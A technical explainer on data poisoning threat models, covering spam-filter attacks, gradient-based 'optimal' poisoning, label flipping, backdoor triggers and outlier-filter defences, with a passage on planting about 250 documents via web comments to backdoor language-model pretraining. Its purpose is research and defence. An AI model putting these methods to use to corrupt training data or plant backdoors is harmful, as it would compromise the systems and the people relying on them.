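# Threat models for data poisoning that cover the whole machine-learning pipeline

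## How training data reaches a model, and how attackers can corrupt it

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers corrupted a program that generated detection signatures for computer worms. Others have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

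Before a learning algorithm runs, engineers usually collect data, label it, turn it into numbers, discard some of it and choose settings. This sequence is the pipeline, and poisoned data has to pass through it too. Much of the research on poisoning has looked only at the learning algorithm, as if every corrupted example reached it intact.

### A spam filter, from inbox to model

A spam filter is a convenient example because its operators keep retraining it on messages from strangers. Most of the details come from two real systems. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) describes Gmail's defences, and *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) reports experimental attacks on the open-source filter SpamBayes.

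Data collection is the first stage of the pipeline, and when the data is email, anyone who can send a message can contribute to it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) calls this active manipulation, because outsiders deliver samples directly to whoever is assembling the dataset. In passive manipulation, attackers leave corrupted material on the web and wait for a crawler to collect it.

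The messages then need labels. Gmail took many of its labels from users clicking "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", and these were unreliable even without an attacker. Users mark only the filter's mistakes, and many never click. Taylor and colleagues warned that if fewer than half the recipients of a new spam campaign report it, choosing training examples carelessly could leave most of that campaign labeled as legitimate mail.

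Feature extraction turns each message into numbers. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes one common scheme, in which the operator reduces words to their stems, drops very common ones and counts how often each remaining dictionary word occurs. Longer emails tend to have larger counts, so designers often rescale features to a common range to keep length from dominating. SpamBayes has little need for scaling because it records only whether a word is present.

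At this point the operator may run an outlier filter, which removes training points that look unusual (also called data sanitization). In a related defense, Nelson and colleagues trained small models with and without each message and rejected the message if it noticeably increased errors. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) proposes using a group of models to screen new malware samples before a detector retrains on them, and *WAPP* (2026) applies a trust filter to live web traffic before a firewall learns its rules from it.

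Poisoned data can also influence a model's settings. The spam filter SpamBayes gives every message a score from 0 to 1 and by default treats scores up to 0.15 as legitimate mail ("ham"), scores above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as unsure. An operator can instead choose the two cut-offs using the training data, including any poisoned messages in it. Nelson and colleagues tested choosing the cut-offs this way as a defence. With 1% of the training messages poisoned, the filter classified no ham as spam, but it classified almost all the spam as unsure.

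Training, for SpamBayes, is mostly counting. Suppose the training set holds S spam and H ham messages, and a given word occurs in s of the spam and h of the ham. The word's raw spam score is

(s/S) / (s/S + h/H),

which is near 1 for a word found mainly in spam and near 0 for a word found mainly in ham. SpamBayes then pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value and combines the most telling words into a score for the whole message. Take 5,000 messages of each kind and a word that occurs in 100 ham and 10 spam messages. Its score is 0.09. Now add 101 spam messages that all contain it, and the score rises to 0.52. If those 101 messages contain an entire dictionary, every innocent word drifts upwards at once.

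Finally, the operator tests the model on messages held back from training. If these also come from user reports, an attacker may have corrupted the test set as well as the model. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) draws on experience running anti-abuse work at Google and recommends a curated "golden" dataset that each new model must classify correctly before launch.

The cycle then repeats, weekly in the scenario that Nelson and colleagues assumed. Retraining gives an attacker repeated chances, so *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) lists poisoning twice in its inventory of attacks, once against the original datasets and once at retraining. Retraining also helps the defender, who knows which batch is new and can compare it with an older, possibly clean model, whereas in a first training run the attack messages are mixed in with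 everything else.

### Poisoning, evasion and the kinds of damage

Poisoning changes the model, while evasion disguises the input and leaves the model as it is. Gmail has faced both. Bursztein describes an evasion attack by a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several repeated attachments. The spammer put a hidden attachment full of reputable web domains before it to make the message look legitimate. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers also made at least four large attempts to poison the filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam".

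Those false reports resemble label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels of training examples but not their features. In the SpamBayes attacks, by contrast, the attack messages were correctly labeled as spam, and the harm came from the words in them.

An indiscriminate attack tries to raise the model's overall error. Nelson and colleagues filled spam messages with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. After they added 101 of these messages to 10,000 clean training messages, the spam filter SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would gain nothing from keeping it on.

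A targeted attack aims at particular inputs. In the 2008 scenario, a contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in the customer's spam folder sends the customer spam containing words likely to appear in the bid. When the attacker added 300 emails to 5,000 clean ones and guessed only 30% of the target's words, the classification changed for 60% of the target messages. In a small preliminary test, the effect-based filter caught every dictionary-stuffed message and flagged no ordinary spam, but it could not distinguish the targeted attack emails from ordinary ones, because the email they harm has not arrived yet.

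In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to associate a trigger with a label the attacker chooses. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small magenta square pasted onto some training images, all relabelled "airliner". The trained model classifies ordinary pictures correctly but labels a military jet with a magenta square on it as an airliner. The paper cites success rates near 98% from altering as little as 0.1% of a dataset. The attack requires both altering the training data and putting the trigger into an input after training.

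### What a threat model has to specify

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and which system they are attacking. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) surveys more than 100 papers, organised by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

The attacker's goal includes both the type of attack and the type of harm. An availability violation makes the system useless to legitimate users, while an integrity violation lets malicious activity through without disrupting normal operation. The use of these terms is not entirely consistent. Nelson and colleagues counted their targeted attack as an availability violation because it blocks legitimate mail, but NIST classifies targeted poisoning under integrity.

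An attacker can have perfect, limited or no knowledge of the system. *Wild Patterns* (2017) defines perfect knowledge as knowing the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Limited knowledge can mean several things. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) distinguishes an attacker who knows the features and the algorithm but has to gather substitute data from one who has the data but has to train a substitute model. An attacker with no knowledge may still be able to query the system and observe its outputs.

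Hardly any real attacker knows everything. Researchers still assume perfect knowledge because it gives a worst case and because, as *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) notes, security that depends on the attacker's ignorance has a poor record. But the four-item list of attacker knowledge in *Wild Patterns* has no separate entry for a filter, so an analyst can grant the attacker "perfect" knowledge of a learner without asking whether the attacker knows about the filter in front of it. NIST includes this knowledge by counting adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence they must pass, as part of the full-knowledge case.

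Attackers differ in which data they can affect and how. Some can only insert new examples, while others can modify existing ones. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they change labels, inputs or both. In the SpamBayes experiments, the attacker could write any message body but had little control over the headers, and every attack email entered training as spam. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who own or supply data cannot access a model's settings. This is true of direct access, but the SpamBayes cut-offs show that they can influence settings indirectly when the operator tunes those settings on the supplied data.

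The poisoned fraction is the number of poisoned points divided by the size of the training set, and reports of it should state whether that size includes the poisoned points. Five poisoned points added to 100 clean ones are 5% of the clean set but 4.8% of the combined set. The choice of unit, such as messages or words, matters more. In the 2008 experiments, 204 attack emails made up 2% of the combined messages but contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original dataset. Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% as a small amount of poisoning, but 10% of a language model's training data would be a huge amount of text. For such models, a raw count may be the better measure. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to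 plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model or dataset.

### Attacking the learner and attacking the system

The system under attack is the part of the threat model that analysts most easily leave implicit. A learner-only analysis assumes that all poisoned data reaches the learning algorithm unfiltered and that preprocessing is fixed. In a whole-pipeline analysis, the attacker faces every step between data collection and the trained model. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues drew this contrast in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), where they objected to the name "optimal" for attacks that choose poisoned points by optimisation to maximise the trained model's error. These attacks were optimal against the learner, but their designers had usually required only that each point be a valid input, without considering whether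 it would look unusual.

Suppose a very simple learner averages 100 honest values, all within 3 of zero and with mean 0. An attacker adds five more values, each equal to x. The 105 values sum to 5x, so the mean moves from 0 to 5x/105. If the learner does nothing except average the values, the attacker should make x as large as possible. Setting x = 100 shifts the mean by 4.76, and x = 1,000 shifts it by 47.6.

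A filter that discards every value further than 3 from zero before averaging removes the five values at 100 and keeps all the honest values, so the mean returns to exactly 0. If the five values are at 3 instead, they pass the filter and shift the mean by 15/105, or 0.143.

| Value of the five added points | Shift in the mean, no filter | Shift in the mean, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
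| 3 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 3.1 | 0.148 | 0 |
| 100 | 4.76 | 0 |

The best attack on the average therefore fails against the system. The best attack on the system does about a thirty-third of the damage of the attack at 100, so it looks weak to anyone who studies only the average. But no other choice of five values does more damage to the system, because the filter allows only points from −3 to 3 into training. This range is called the feasible set.

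The filter makes poisoning harder but does not prevent it. To move the mean by 1, the attacker now needs 50 points at 3, a third of the combined set, whereas five points at 21 were enough without the filter. The attacker also needs to know the cut-off, since the filter would remove points placed at 3.1. The example favours the defender because it uses a fixed filter, whose rule the poisoned data cannot change. Many real filters are data-dependent, meaning that the operator estimates the rule from data that may itself contain poison.

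Real pipelines also have several stages at which planted text can be lost. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a language model's training data. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages. When they simulated planting text in those sections, 71.9% of it survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality. Together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13% for any one page. Getting 250 documents into the training data would thus take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which they judge feasible with automated commenting. Planting text in advertisements would fail because their content does not appear in the extracted text. Under an analysis limited to the learner, the same sentence would look equally dangerous in a comment and in an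 advertisement.

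## Poisoning attacks designed against the learning algorithm alone

An attacker can easily work out where to put poisoned values when a learner only averages its data, but it is much harder to work out which fake email would most damage a spam filter with hundreds of word features. In 2012 researchers began to treat this as an optimisation problem, using a computer to search for the poisoned points that maximise the trained model's error. These searches produced the "optimal" attacks on the learner.

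### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Training is already an optimisation, because the learner looks for the parameters that make its training loss as small as possible. The attacker's search has to contain the learner's. In slightly simplified notation, Paudice and colleagues write the problem like this:

choose P from F to maximise A(V, w*),

where w* is the w that minimises T(D ∪ P, w).

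- D is the clean training set.
- P is the set of poisoned points, limited to a fixed number. Each has features x_p and a label y_p.
- F is the feasible set, from which the attacker must pick the points.
- w stands for the model's parameters, such as one weight per word, and w* for the values that training arrives at.
- T is the training loss, often with an added penalty on large weights.
- V is the validation set, made up of clean examples that the attacker keeps out of training.
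- A is the trained model's loss on V.

The attacker proposes poisoned points P, works out what the learner would learn from D and P together, and checks how badly the resulting model does on V. The poisoned points affect A only by changing w*, because V does not contain them.

A is a loss rather than a count of mistakes because a count changes in jumps, and between jumps it doesn't show which way to move a point. Using a loss instead seems to make little difference. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) plotted both for a simple dataset and found that the loss followed the error rate closely.

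Attackers who want to cause particular mistakes can use the same scheme with a different A. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González and colleagues filled V with handwritten 8s labelled as 3s and minimised the loss on it. Adding up to 40 poisoned points to 1,000 clean ones raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%, and raised the error rate on 3s only slightly.

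The combined problem is hard even when training is easy. It is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. In practice, attackers settle for improving the poisoned points step by step.

### Moving a poisoned point uphill

The usual starting point is a copy of a genuine example with its label flipped. The attacker then keeps the label fixed and adjusts the features:

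1. Train the model on D and P together.
2. Compute the gradient of A with respect to x_p, which is the direction in which moving the point raises the validation loss fastest.
3. Move x_p a short way in that direction.
4. If the point has left the feasible set, project it back, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed point. When each feature has a minimum and a maximum, projection just clips every value to that range.

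The attacker repeats these steps until A stops rising. Each round replaces x_p with Π(x_p + η · dA/dx_p), where η is the step size and Π is the projection.

The second step is the difficult one. By the chain rule,

dA/dx_p = (dA/dw*) × (dw*/dx_p).

The first factor is easy to compute because it measures only how the validation loss depends on the parameters. The other factor measures how the result of training would change if the poisoned point moved slightly. An attacker could estimate it by slightly changing each feature in turn and retraining, but even a small image of 784 pixels would require 784 training runs for every step.

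The implicit function theorem avoids this. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradient of T with respect to w is zero. If x_p moves a little, w* has to move too, by just enough to keep that gradient at zero. Working out how much gives

dw*/dx_p = −H⁻¹M,

where H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of T with respect to the parameters, and M contains the mixed second derivatives with respect to the parameters and the poisoned features.

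The averaging learner is a good check on the theorem. Suppose there are 100 honest values with mean 0 and one poisoned value x. The average is the w that minimises half the sum of squared distances to all 101 values. The gradient of this objective is 101w − x, so H is 101 and M is −1, and the theorem gives dw*/dx = 1/101. This agrees with differentiating the average, x/101, directly.

The derivative exists only if the gradient of T changes smoothly with both the parameters and the poisoned features, and H is invertible. Training must also have reached the minimum, because the derivation assumes that the gradient is zero. Convex training losses help because any point where their gradient is zero is a global minimum. If features are whole numbers, such as word counts, attackers can't take small steps and use the gradient only as a guide to which feature to change.

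Even when the derivative exists, following it may not lead to the most damaging poisoned value, so an attack called "optimal" aims for the maximum damage but does not necessarily achieve it. Suppose the allowed range in the averaging example is −3 to 5, and A is half the mean squared distance from w* to clean validation values that also average 0. The gradient of A is then x/101², which has the same sign as x. Starting from −1, the poisoned value moves to −3 and stops at this local maximum, although 5 would do more damage. Starting from exactly 0, it never moves. Models with many features can have many local maxima, and moving one point at a time can miss combinations that work well together. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) moves a whole batch of points at once, which lets the search find such combinations, but it can still stop at a local maximum.

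### From support vector machines to neural networks

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov chose the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Training penalises points that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side, and points safely beyond the margin have no influence on the result. The solution therefore changes smoothly only as long as no point switches between these groups. To handle this, the researchers moved the poisoned point in many tiny steps and updated the SVM after each. They started with a flipped label because a poisoned point that sits safely among examples of its own label has no influence, so its gradient is zero and the attack stalls.

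They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images. In the runs shown, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The changes to the image were visible. For example, a 7 labelled as a 1 gradually straightened until it resembled a 1. Results varied a lot between runs because the datasets were small.

The paper also lists two assumptions that matter for a real pipeline. The first is that the attacker controls the labels of the poisoned points, which is doubtful when trusted people assign them. The second is that the attacker can produce real data with the chosen features. This is simple for an image whose pixels are the features, but an email attacker needs an email that feature extraction turns into the chosen values. Biggio and colleagues left both problems open.

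The next attack reached a little further into the pipeline, to feature selection. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) targeted LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, which all fit a weighted sum of the features by minimising squared error plus a penalty on the weights. LASSO penalises the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, so it selects features as it learns. Ridge regression penalises their squares, and the elastic net uses both penalties.

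The absolute value has a kink at zero, where its slope could be anything from −1 to 1. The condition for a minimum of the training loss determines which slope applies, so the attacker has only one direction to try. The choice of penalty also affects whether H is invertible. Ridge guarantees an inverse by adding a positive amount to H's diagonal, but LASSO adds nothing, so a feature with the same value in every training example is enough to make the formula fail.

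Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on a detector of malicious PDF files that used counts of 114 keywords as features and was trained on 300 files. Adding 75 poisoned files, 20% of the combined set, raised LASSO's error from about 2% to 20%. Poisoning less than 5% of the training data was enough to disrupt feature selection, with the features LASSO picked overlapping its original choice about as much as a random selection would. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker had only substitute data from the same source. Ridge was somewhat more robust, possibly because it spreads its weights over more features.

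To restrict the attacker, the experimenters capped each keyword count at 20 before training, which limited all these results. They noted that without a cap, an attacker could add any number of keywords to a file and influence the model arbitrarily.

Neither method was practical for neural networks. For a model with m parameters, the time needed to invert H grows with m³ and the memory with m². A small image classifier with 450,000 parameters has an H with about 200 billion entries. Some techniques avoid writing H out, but they still require training to run until the gradient is almost exactly zero, and engineers usually stop training a network well before that.

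Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this problem in 2017 by treating the trained model as the result of a fixed number of gradient descent steps, rather than as the exact minimum of the training loss. Most of their experiments used between 60 and 200 steps. Each step is a simple formula, so the chain rule can trace the influence of x_p through the steps, from the last to the first. Storing the parameters from every step would take a lot of memory, so the attack reconstructs them by running the descent in reverse, adding back what each step subtracted. They called this back-gradient optimisation.

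The reconstruction is approximate because a forward step uses the gradient at the old parameters, but only the new parameters are available when reversing it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that plain gradient descent is not exactly reversible, and that reversing training causes numerical precision problems in practice.

In the 2017 experiments, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data could push the error of two linear spam filters up to 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden neurons up to 25%. When Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones, the error of a larger image network did not increase significantly, while that of a linear classifier rose from 2% to 4.3%. They suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, at least to such small amounts of poison.

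Later work suggests that this was partly a weakness of the attack. Engstrom and colleagues computed exact gradients by saving a few checkpoints and rerunning the training between them. They altered 1,000 of the 40,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, and accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack, under the same limits, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Ordinary training often gave infinite or useless gradients, so they redesigned the learner to make its results change more smoothly. When they trained an ordinary learner on the altered images, accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

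*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) continues work on the older, implicit approach. It includes poisoning among its test problems and uses a low-compute approximation to the curvature that H describes.

### Why the search often ends at the edge

All these attacks need a feasible set, and for linear models its limits largely determine the attack's solution. A linear classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant, and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of f(x). If a poisoned point labelled +1 moves in a direction where f falls, f drops by the same amount for every unit of distance, without limit. The SVM's penalty on the point, max(0, 1 − f(x)), eventually grows in proportion to the distance, and the squared error, (f(x) − 1)², eventually grows with the square of the distance.

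The learner minimises the total loss over all training points, so a single point with a very large loss can outweigh many genuine ones, and training shifts the boundary to reduce that loss.

Suppose a dataset with one feature has 25 clean points labelled −1 that average −1.5 and 25 labelled +1 that average 1.5, and each class has a variance of 0.6. Least squares fits a line with an average squared error of 0.211. An attacker then adds one poisoned point labelled +1 on the negative side, and least squares fits the line again.

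| Position of the poisoned point | Squared error of the original model on that point | Average squared error on clean data after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 3.2 | 0.213 |
| −4 | 9.6 | 0.230 |
| −10 | 39 | 0.402 |
| −40 | 486 | 0.940 |

A wrongly labelled point in the middle of the other class barely affects the model, but at −40, one point among 51 ruins it. In this example, the error on the clean data keeps rising until the point is more than 100 units out, far beyond anything the genuine data would contain, and then levels off near 1, the error of a model that predicts 0 for everything.

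Biggio and colleagues saw the same behaviour in two dimensions. They drew 25 training points per class from two round Gaussian distributions, centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) with variance 0.6 in each direction. Because the linear SVM's error surface had no upper limit, they confined the poisoned point to a box from −4 to 4 on both axes. Gradient ascent moved the point to a corner of the box. Paudice and colleagues repeated the experiment with a LASSO-like classifier and the same distributions and box, and their point also ended on the boundary.

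The researchers chose the limit of 4 rather than deriving it from the data, and a bigger box would have let the point go further. Every corner of this box is at least 4.7 units, or about six standard deviations, from the centre of either cloud, so the "optimal" point is an obvious outlier even with the constraint.

The result depends on the model being linear. Biggio and colleagues also tested the attack on an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, which treats points as less similar the farther apart they are. A very distant point then has almost no effect on predictions near the genuine data, and the attack found a good local maximum without the smaller box.

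*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves what an optimal attack looks like in one simplified case. The data has one feature and two equally common Gaussian classes, the classifier's weight can only be 1 or −1, and poisoned values must lie in a feasible set, here the interval from −u to u. If the interval is wide enough, some optimal attack puts all its points at the two ends, labelled +1 at −u and −1 at u. The paper also proves a more general upper bound for linear models. The error after the best possible attack is at most the clean loss plus the ratio of poisoned to clean points times a term that grows with the width of the feasible set along the clean model's weights. An attack may fall well short of this bound, but shrinking the feasible set lowers the bound.

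Limits on the features also matter for neural networks. The earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point in the CIFAR-10 comparison, but by more in its designers' own tests. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their own requirement that every poisoned image have valid pixel values.

Poisoning points can also do harm without lying far from the genuine data. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) asked whether attacks on linear classifiers need to solve the two-level problem. Its shortcut places wrongly labelled points where the other class is densest, without retraining the model or seeing its training data. In a two-dimensional illustration, this location was far from the one that the two-level problem favours. Yet on pairs of digits and CIFAR-10 images, the shortcut did about as much damage as the gradient attacks, and sometimes more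 when the model had only a weak penalty on large weights. Gradient ascent may have stopped at mediocre local maxima. Whatever the reason, its results are a poor guide to how much damage an attacker can do with points placed among the genuine data.

### Changing only the labels

Label flipping is a much simpler problem for the attacker, who only has to decide which labels to change. In random label flipping, the attacker chooses them at random. Informed label flipping takes more work. In the version that Paudice and colleagues used, the attacker trains a classifier on the clean data, calculates the squared error each example would have with the opposite label, and flips the labels of the examples with the largest errors.

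Most gradient attacks also start from flipped labels, so comparing the two methods shows how much an attacker gains by controlling the features. Muñoz-González and colleagues' gradient attack raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%, while the same number of random label flips raised it only to 2.1%.

An attacker who can flip labels but not change features does less damage, because they can't increase a point's loss by moving it outward. In the one-feature example, flipping the label of a typical negative example gives it a squared error of 3.2. An informed attacker would flip the most extreme negative example, probably near −3, where the error is about 6.7. An attacker who can choose the features can place a point at −40, where the error is 486. Flipping an existing label has a small advantage over adding a mislabelled copy because it also removes a correct example.

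*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) considers an intermediate version for regression, where the model predicts a number. The attacker can shift the target values of real examples by any amount within a total budget, but cannot change their features.

The same restriction keeps poisoned points within the range of the original dataset, because a flipped example has the features of a real one. It can still look odd for its new label. In the two-cloud example, a point from the centre of one class is 3 units from the centre of the other, or almost four standard deviations, while the corners on the far side of the box are 6.8 units away, or nearly nine. When classes overlap more, a flipped example stands out less. Random flips stand out least on average, because informed flips tend to pick examples deep inside their original class, which are further from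 genuine examples of the new one.

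## How filtering outliers changes which attack does more harm

If the most damaging points for a linear classifier lie far from the genuine data, a filter that removes unusual points should catch them, but it should have more trouble with flipped labels. In 2018, Paudice and colleagues tested both expectations by attacking two classifiers with and without an outlier filter. On email data, one attack did more harm than the other without the filter but less harm with it. They concluded that worst-case analysis should cover the entire machine-learning system rather than the learning algorithm alone.

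### A detector for each class

The defence suits an operator who regularly retrains a model on newly collected data. Checking all the new data by hand would take too long, but the operator can check a small part of it and treat that part as trusted. The filter then works like this:

1. Split the trusted examples by label, such as spam and ham.
2. Fit a separate outlier detector to each class. The detector gives every point a score, and a higher score means that the point looks less like the class.
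3. Score the trusted examples themselves and choose a percentile of their scores as the threshold. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of the class's trusted examples score above it.
4. Score each new example with the detector for the label it carries, and remove the example if its score is above the threshold.

Using a separate outlier detector for each class matters for catching label flipping. A ham email relabelled as spam is still an ordinary email, so a detector fitted to all email would probably not flag it. A detector fitted only to spam might flag it because it looks unlike actual spam.

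The percentile sets how much genuine data the operator gives up. The filter should discard about 1% of genuine examples at the 99th percentile and about 10% at the 90th, where it is also stricter with poisoned points. With a small trusted set, a high percentile depends on very few examples. The email experiment had 200 trusted emails, of which about 80 would have been spam, so the one or two most unusual trusted spam messages set the limit for the whole class.

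The operator computes the filter's thresholds from trusted examples only. As long as the attacker can't reach those examples, the filter is fixed, meaning that poisoned data cannot move its thresholds.

### Scoring how unusual a point is

The simplest score is the distance from a point to its neighbours among the trusted examples of the class. Paudice and colleagues used the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, so a single odd trusted example can't make a poisoned point beside it look normal. Comparing every new point with every trusted example is slow for large datasets, so they also tried two faster versions that use only 20 randomly drawn trusted examples. One draws a new sample for each point and measures the distance to the fifth-nearest member. The other, the sampled-neighbour filter, uses the same sample for every point and measures the distance to the nearest member.

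The local outlier factor accounts for how tightly packed a value's neighbours are. Suppose the trusted values of a single feature are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. A new value of 9 is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, while a new value of 0.8 is only 0.5 away, so 9 looks more unusual by distance alone. But the trusted values near 9 are 1 apart, and those near 0.8 are 0.1 apart. With one neighbour, the local outlier factor is therefore 1/1 = 1 for 9, which is ordinary, and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for 0.8. The experiments used five neighbours and averaged their densities.

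A one-class SVM finds the boundary that separates most of the trusted examples from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible. A point x gets the score ρ − w·x, where w and ρ describe the boundary, so points on the origin's side have positive scores. Paudice and colleagues used no kernel, so their boundary is flat and restricts points in only one direction. A point extremely far out on the side away from the origin gets a low score and passes.

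### The optimal attack with and without the filter

The email experiment used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails. Paudice and colleagues reduced each email to 54 features recording whether particular terms were present, and removed duplicates, which left 4,100. They split these at random ten times into 200 training emails, 200 trusted emails for the detectors, 400 for the attacker's validation set and 3,300 for testing. The second experiment trained a classifier to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It used 800 training images, 800 trusted images and 1,000 validation images.

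The learner was a linear classifier that minimised squared error, with a LASSO penalty on MNIST only. The attacker knew the learner and its training data, and used gradient ascent to place the poisoned points, but did not account for the filter. Percentages of poison are relative to the clean training set, so at 20% the attacker added 40 emails to 200 clean ones, or 160 images to 800, and the poison made up a sixth of the combined set.

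The table gives average test errors with each filter's threshold at the 99th percentile.

| Filter | Spambase, no poison | Spambase, 20% poison | MNIST, no poison | MNIST, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 0.195 | 0.037 | 0.391 |
| Fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| Sampled neighbour | 0.113 | 0.116 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.041 | 0.079 |
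| One-class SVM | 0.114 | 0.137 | 0.039 | 0.078 |

On Spambase, the fifth-nearest-neighbour filter gave the same average error at every level of poison from 0% to 20%, as one would expect if it removed every poisoned email. The sampled-neighbour filter did almost as well with far fewer comparisons. The one-class SVM was the weakest filter, possibly because its boundary is flat. None of the filters did much harm when there was no attack.

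The attack did much more harm on MNIST, which has 784 features and only 800 training images. It raised the error more than tenfold, although results varied a lot between splits (standard deviation 0.16). The best filters brought the error down to about 0.07, still nearly twice the clean error.

Most of this remaining error was already present at 5% poison, when the sampled-neighbour filter left an error of 0.062. A few poisoned images that passed the filter could have caused it. The LASSO penalty is another possible cause, because the experimenters chose its strength by cross-validation on data that contained the attack's starting points. If the filtered classifier kept that penalty strength, removing the poisoned images would not have undone its effect.

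The local outlier factor had the lowest error on Spambase but the highest on MNIST. Lowering its threshold to the 90th percentile on MNIST raised the error at 20% poison from 0.079 to 0.155, presumably because the stricter filter discarded useful images while poisoned ones got through. Paudice and colleagues suspect that density is too hard to estimate with so many features.

### Label flipping overtakes the optimal attack

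For the label-flipping tests, Paudice and colleagues used only the sampled-neighbour filter at the 99th percentile. They tried random and informed flipping on the same ten splits. Because random flipping and the filter both involve chance, they ran each setting of random flipping 1,000 times.

| Attack on Spambase at 20% | Error without the filter | Error with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 0.113 |
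| Optimal attack | 0.195 | 0.116 |
| Random label flipping | 0.180 | 0.149 |

Label flipping does slightly less harm than the optimal attack without the outlier filter, but clearly more with it, causing about 110 more mistakes than the optimal attack on the 3,300 test emails. The filter removes about 96% of the error that the optimal attack adds, but only about 47% of the error that label flipping adds.

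The flipping figures appear to be for random flips, because Paudice and colleagues give them as an example while explaining why random flips are hard to detect. Random flips stand out less than informed ones but also do less damage. Paudice and colleagues report that the filter had limited success against informed flipping on Spambase too, but don't give the errors.

The evidence for a reversal on MNIST is weaker. The filter did reduce the harm from informed flipping there, and the discussion gives no filtered error for random flipping. The ranking would reverse only if flipping left an error above 0.07, the error that remains after the optimal attack is filtered. Paudice and colleagues state a general conclusion about label flipping, but all the numbers they quote for it come from Spambase.

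Spambase also limited the optimal attack's advantage. Each feature could only be 0 or 1, so the attacker could not push word counts far beyond those in the genuine data. Before filtering, the two attacks differed by only 0.015. The optimal attack could have a much larger advantage on a dataset that allows a wider range of feature values, but its points would probably also be easier to detect.

A defence made specifically for wrong labels did no better in this test. It changes the loss function instead of removing data. If every label flips with probability ρ, the learner can replace the ordinary loss ℓ on an example with

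((1 − ρ) × ℓ with the given label − ρ × ℓ with the opposite label) / (1 − 2ρ).

On average over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. But computing it requires ρ, which Paudice and colleagues had to estimate by cross-validation. Against random flipping, the corrected loss helped somewhat on MNIST, but on Spambase the average error was higher than with no defence.

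Later results from a different setting suggest that filters can help against label flipping when the damage is large. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) examined models that many participants train together and found that outlier detection helped most where label flipping had done the most harm. This fits the 2018 finding that more aggressive attacks are easier to detect, though the two studies tested different filters.

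### Neither attack took the filter into account

The Spambase result shows that the worst attack on a learner need not be the worst attack on the pipeline, but it does not show that label flipping is the worst attack on the pipeline. In the earlier averaging example, once the filter is in place, five values at 2 do more harm than five at 100, but five at 3 do even more. Similarly, Paudice and colleagues compared two attacks designed without considering the filter, and one happened to get past it more often.

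With knowledge of the filter, the optimal attacker could have searched only among points with scores below the threshold, and the label flipper could have avoided flips that would stand out. Paudice and colleagues acknowledged this limit, describing their defence as aimed at attackers who "blindly optimize the learner's error". The filtered error of 0.149 therefore shows that an attacker can do at least that much damage, but not how much more an adaptive attack could do.

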